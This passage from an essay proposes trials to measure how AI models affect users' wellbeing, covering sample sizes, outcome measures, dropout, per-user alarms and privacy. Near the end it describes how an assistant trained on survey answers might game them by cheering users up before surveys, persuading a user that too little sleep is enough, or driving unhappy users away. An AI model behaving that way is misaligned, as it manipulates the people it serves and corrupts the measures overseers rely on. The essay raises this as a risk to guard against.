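The daily answers make it easier to tell a real change from a bad day. If daily scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a change between two single days must exceed about 14 points to count as reliable. Comparing seven-day averages instead divides the random error by √7, which lowers the threshold to about 5 points. The real gain would be smaller, since one bad day often leads to another.

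The company would publish the share of people in each group who got reliably better or worse, alongside the average. These invented results show why it should do both:

| After three months | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0 | 0 |
| Reliably better | 5% | 6% |
| No reliable change | 75% | 73% |
| Reliably worse | 5% | 6% |
| No final answer | 15% | 15% |

B helped one more person in 100 than A did and hurt one more, but the versions look equivalent in the first row alone. To learn whether either version is better than having no assistant, the company would need a third group who agreed to stop using assistants, as in the Stanford trial.

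### How many people it would need

Suppose 5% of users get reliably worse with one version and 6% with the other. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.05 and 0.06, the bracket comes to 0.1039 and the squared difference to 0.0001, so each group needs about 8,150 people. Smaller differences quickly become expensive:

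| Deterioration rises from 5% to | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% | 430 |
| 8% | 1,060 |
| 6% | 8,150 |
| 5.5% | 31,200 |

In a clinical trial with 250 people in each group, an average of 12 or 13 would get worse with one version and 15 with the other. The trial would have only about an 8% chance of a statistically significant result, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the versions are equally safe. Yet one more person in 100 getting worse would be a lot of people on a service the size of ChatGPT, which Sharma and colleagues note has had more than 800 million weekly users.

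A service that large could easily find enough participants. If 20% dropped out, the study would need to start with about 20,400 people across both groups. If only 1% of those invited agreed, the company would have to invite about 2 million people, or 0.25% of its weekly users.

Whether the average change or the count of people who got worse is more sensitive depends on how the harm is spread. If the worse version shifted everyone slightly in the same direction, enough to raise the deterioration rate from 5% to 6%, the shift in the average could be detected with about 1,900 people per group. If it instead affected only one person in 100, who would otherwise have stayed the same but got worse by two standard deviations of the change scores, the rate would again rise from 5% to 6%. The average would shift less, and detecting that shift would take about 39,000 people per group.

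Psychotic episodes and suicide attempts are too rare for even this design to study. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000 people would take about 235,000 people in each group. For such events, Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and that consenting patients donate their transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these to health records of hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. This would require health services as well as companies to cooperate.

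### Choosing what to measure

Because most people use an assistant for practical tasks, an evaluation of ordinary use needs outcomes closer to daily life as well as a questionnaire about distress. Each possible measure has its own blind spots:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Hours slept and trouble falling asleep | Harm that doesn't disturb sleep |
| Human contact | People met and time spent with them | Whether the contact was any good |
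| Skill without the assistant | A short test with the assistant switched off | Skills outside the test |
| Regret about a decision | Asking a month later whether she would decide the same way | Mistakes she hasn't recognised |
| Second rating | Showing her an old reply again weeks later | Effects she can't trace to that reply |

Measuring sleep would probably reveal the nurse's problem, but a user who had become convinced of a conspiracy might sleep well. Less human contact is usually a bad sign, though not for someone who has just left a violent partner. If users are randomly assigned, events that affect sleep or contact for other reasons, such as having a baby or leaving a partner, should be about equally common in both groups. These events make the results noisier without biasing them towards either version of the assistant.

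Users' own reports are a poor substitute for a test of skill. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Anthropic study, 80% of the people interviewed about skills had improved one or learned a new one, but 69% of the new skills depended on AI. Someone who says she has learned to program may be able to program only while Claude is available. Whether that matters depends on the person. Sharma and colleagues, for example, don't think people lose power over their lives when they have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. Participants could therefore say at the start which skills they want to keep.

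Delayed ratings work best for advice that leads to an event. A company could choose conversations at random, including unrated ones, and show the user one reply three weeks later. It would ask what the user did and how it turned out before asking for a rating. Users who had come to regret the advice could say so without searching for the conversation. Users should be able to exclude conversations, since some may not want to reread advice about a subject such as a breakup.

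If one version's ratings fall much further than the other's between the first day and the third week, its advice probably turned out worse. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, only the later ratings differed between the two assistants. But three weeks later, the nurse would probably still approve of an accurate answer about a dose, so delayed ratings can't replace questions about how she is doing.

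Dropout could hide the entire effect. Suppose 80% of each group answer the final questionnaire, and 5% of respondents in each group are worse. If 5% of the missing people are worse in one group and 10% in the other, the true rates are 5% and 6%, but the published rate is 5% for both. With 20% missing, the true rate in either group could be anywhere from 4% to 24%.

The company should therefore keep surveying people who have stopped using the assistant, and pay them for answering rather than for continuing to use it. It could also telephone a random sample of those who don't reply, as the Melbourne researchers did with mothers who had not returned their questionnaires. Logs can't replace these surveys, because a user who stops may be feeling better, feeling worse or trying a competitor's product.

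### Alarms for individual users

Another proposal is to use the weekly answers to warn about individual users. Therapists' alarms compare each client with an expected recovery curve, but nobody seems to have published such curves for assistant users, and most users aren't recovering from anything. A simpler alarm would compare each user with her own starting week. It would go off if the nurse's answers about sleep and worry were reliably worse than in January for three weeks in a row.

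How much someone uses an assistant would be a poor trigger for an alarm. Time spent on Claude.ai had almost no relation to wellbeing in Anthropic's study, and someone who asks 40 questions at two in the morning may be studying for an exam or caring for a baby with a fever. Repeating the same worried question is a more specific sign, but an alarm based on it would require software to search users' private conversations for signs of anxiety.

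In therapy, the warning goes to a professional who knows the client and can ask her about it. Assistant users have nobody in that role. A company employee would be a stranger, and a relative might be part of the problem. If the assistant changed its behaviour without telling the user, it might treat a healthy person as ill, and she would never know why. The user herself seems the best person to warn first, and she could choose in advance to have a friend or her therapist told as well.

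As in therapy, most warnings would be false. Suppose 1% of a million users get seriously worse in a month, and the alarm flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would send 8,000 correct warnings and 49,500 false ones. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If an alarm for those signs were equally accurate, about one in 90 of its warnings would be correct.

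Telling a user "You've slept worse since January. Has anything changed?" does little damage if the assistant is wrong, though even this could persuade some people that they have a disorder. Locking accounts or calling the police on the same evidence would hurt tens of thousands of people who were fine. Morrin warns that too many interruptions may drive users away. Abruptly refusing to continue may also do harm, since crisis-line research suggests that sudden disconnections can interrupt a caller's recovery, although nobody has shown this for chatbots.

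A company could test the alarm by sending a mild warning to a random half of the flagged users who had consented, then comparing how the two halves fared. The benefit might well be smaller than in therapy. Lambert's best results came when therapists received help deciding what to do, and a user who learns only that she is getting worse may not know what to change.

### Objections

A user might say that preferring comfort tonight to better sleep in March is her own business. Measuring her sleep doesn't take that choice away, but changing everyone's assistant because of the results might. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's preference for letting an assistant decide may partly reflect a "robust human desire to defer", and they don't consider deference harmful in itself. A company could ask participants at the start what they want from the assistant and judge it partly by that. It could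 also offer both versions and publish the results of each. It would still have to pick a default, but it already does that, usually knowing less about how the choice affects people.

Privacy is a harder problem, because a file linking someone's moods to her conversations would be valuable to advertisers, employers and divorce lawyers. So far, companies have protected users' privacy partly by not tracking individuals over time. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), Anthropic's researchers looked only at clusters of conversations from many users, which made emotional dependence difficult to study. Privacy rules also limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts.

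Morrin recommends collecting as little data as possible, storing names separately and keeping the data in secure research environments. A university could also hold the answers while the company held the conversations, linked by a random code. The company would then receive only group totals, which are enough to identify a bad version. Alarms about individual users need personal data, so they are harder to justify than the evaluation.

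Some people will object to being experimented on. Companies already give different versions to different users to see which they prefer, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update. The proposed trial would ask permission and also find out how people were doing. Even with consent, no company should assign people to a version it believes is harmful, and an independent board should be able to stop the trial early. Requiring consent would also mean that children and people in crisis were mostly missing from the trial, and Morrin notes that the same measures may not work for adolescents or people with severe mental illness.

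A company may also dislike what it finds. After the Stanford trial, people in the two-week group reported using AI less than other participants, although usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. If an assistant helped the nurse stop asking, the company would lose several messages a night. It would also save some money, because a subscriber who sends fewer messages costs less to serve. Still, the company should publish its analysis plan before the trial and let outside researchers release the results. Anthropic's contracts with its three outside groups come fairly close to this, though the company chose the groups and kept the right to review their work for accuracy, privacy and confidential information.

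Like the old measure, the new one could also become less reliable once developers train assistants to improve it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. An assistant trained to improve users' weekly answers might learn to cheer them up just before the survey, or to persuade the nurse that five hours of sleep is enough. It could also raise the average by annoying unhappy users until they left. Morrin describes the same problem with fixed test prompts, which become less informative once developers train models on them.

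The company should therefore keep the survey answers out of training and set aside at least one outcome that it never uses to choose between versions, such as a skill test run by outsiders. If the survey answers improved but skill test scores and sleep did not, the survey would probably have stopped measuring what it was meant to.

Even choosing the version with the best results makes that version look better than it is. Suppose a company tests 20 versions on 8,150 people each, and the true deterioration rate is 5% for all of them. The best version would typically show a rate of about 4.5% by luck alone. Testing it again on new users would reveal most of that error.
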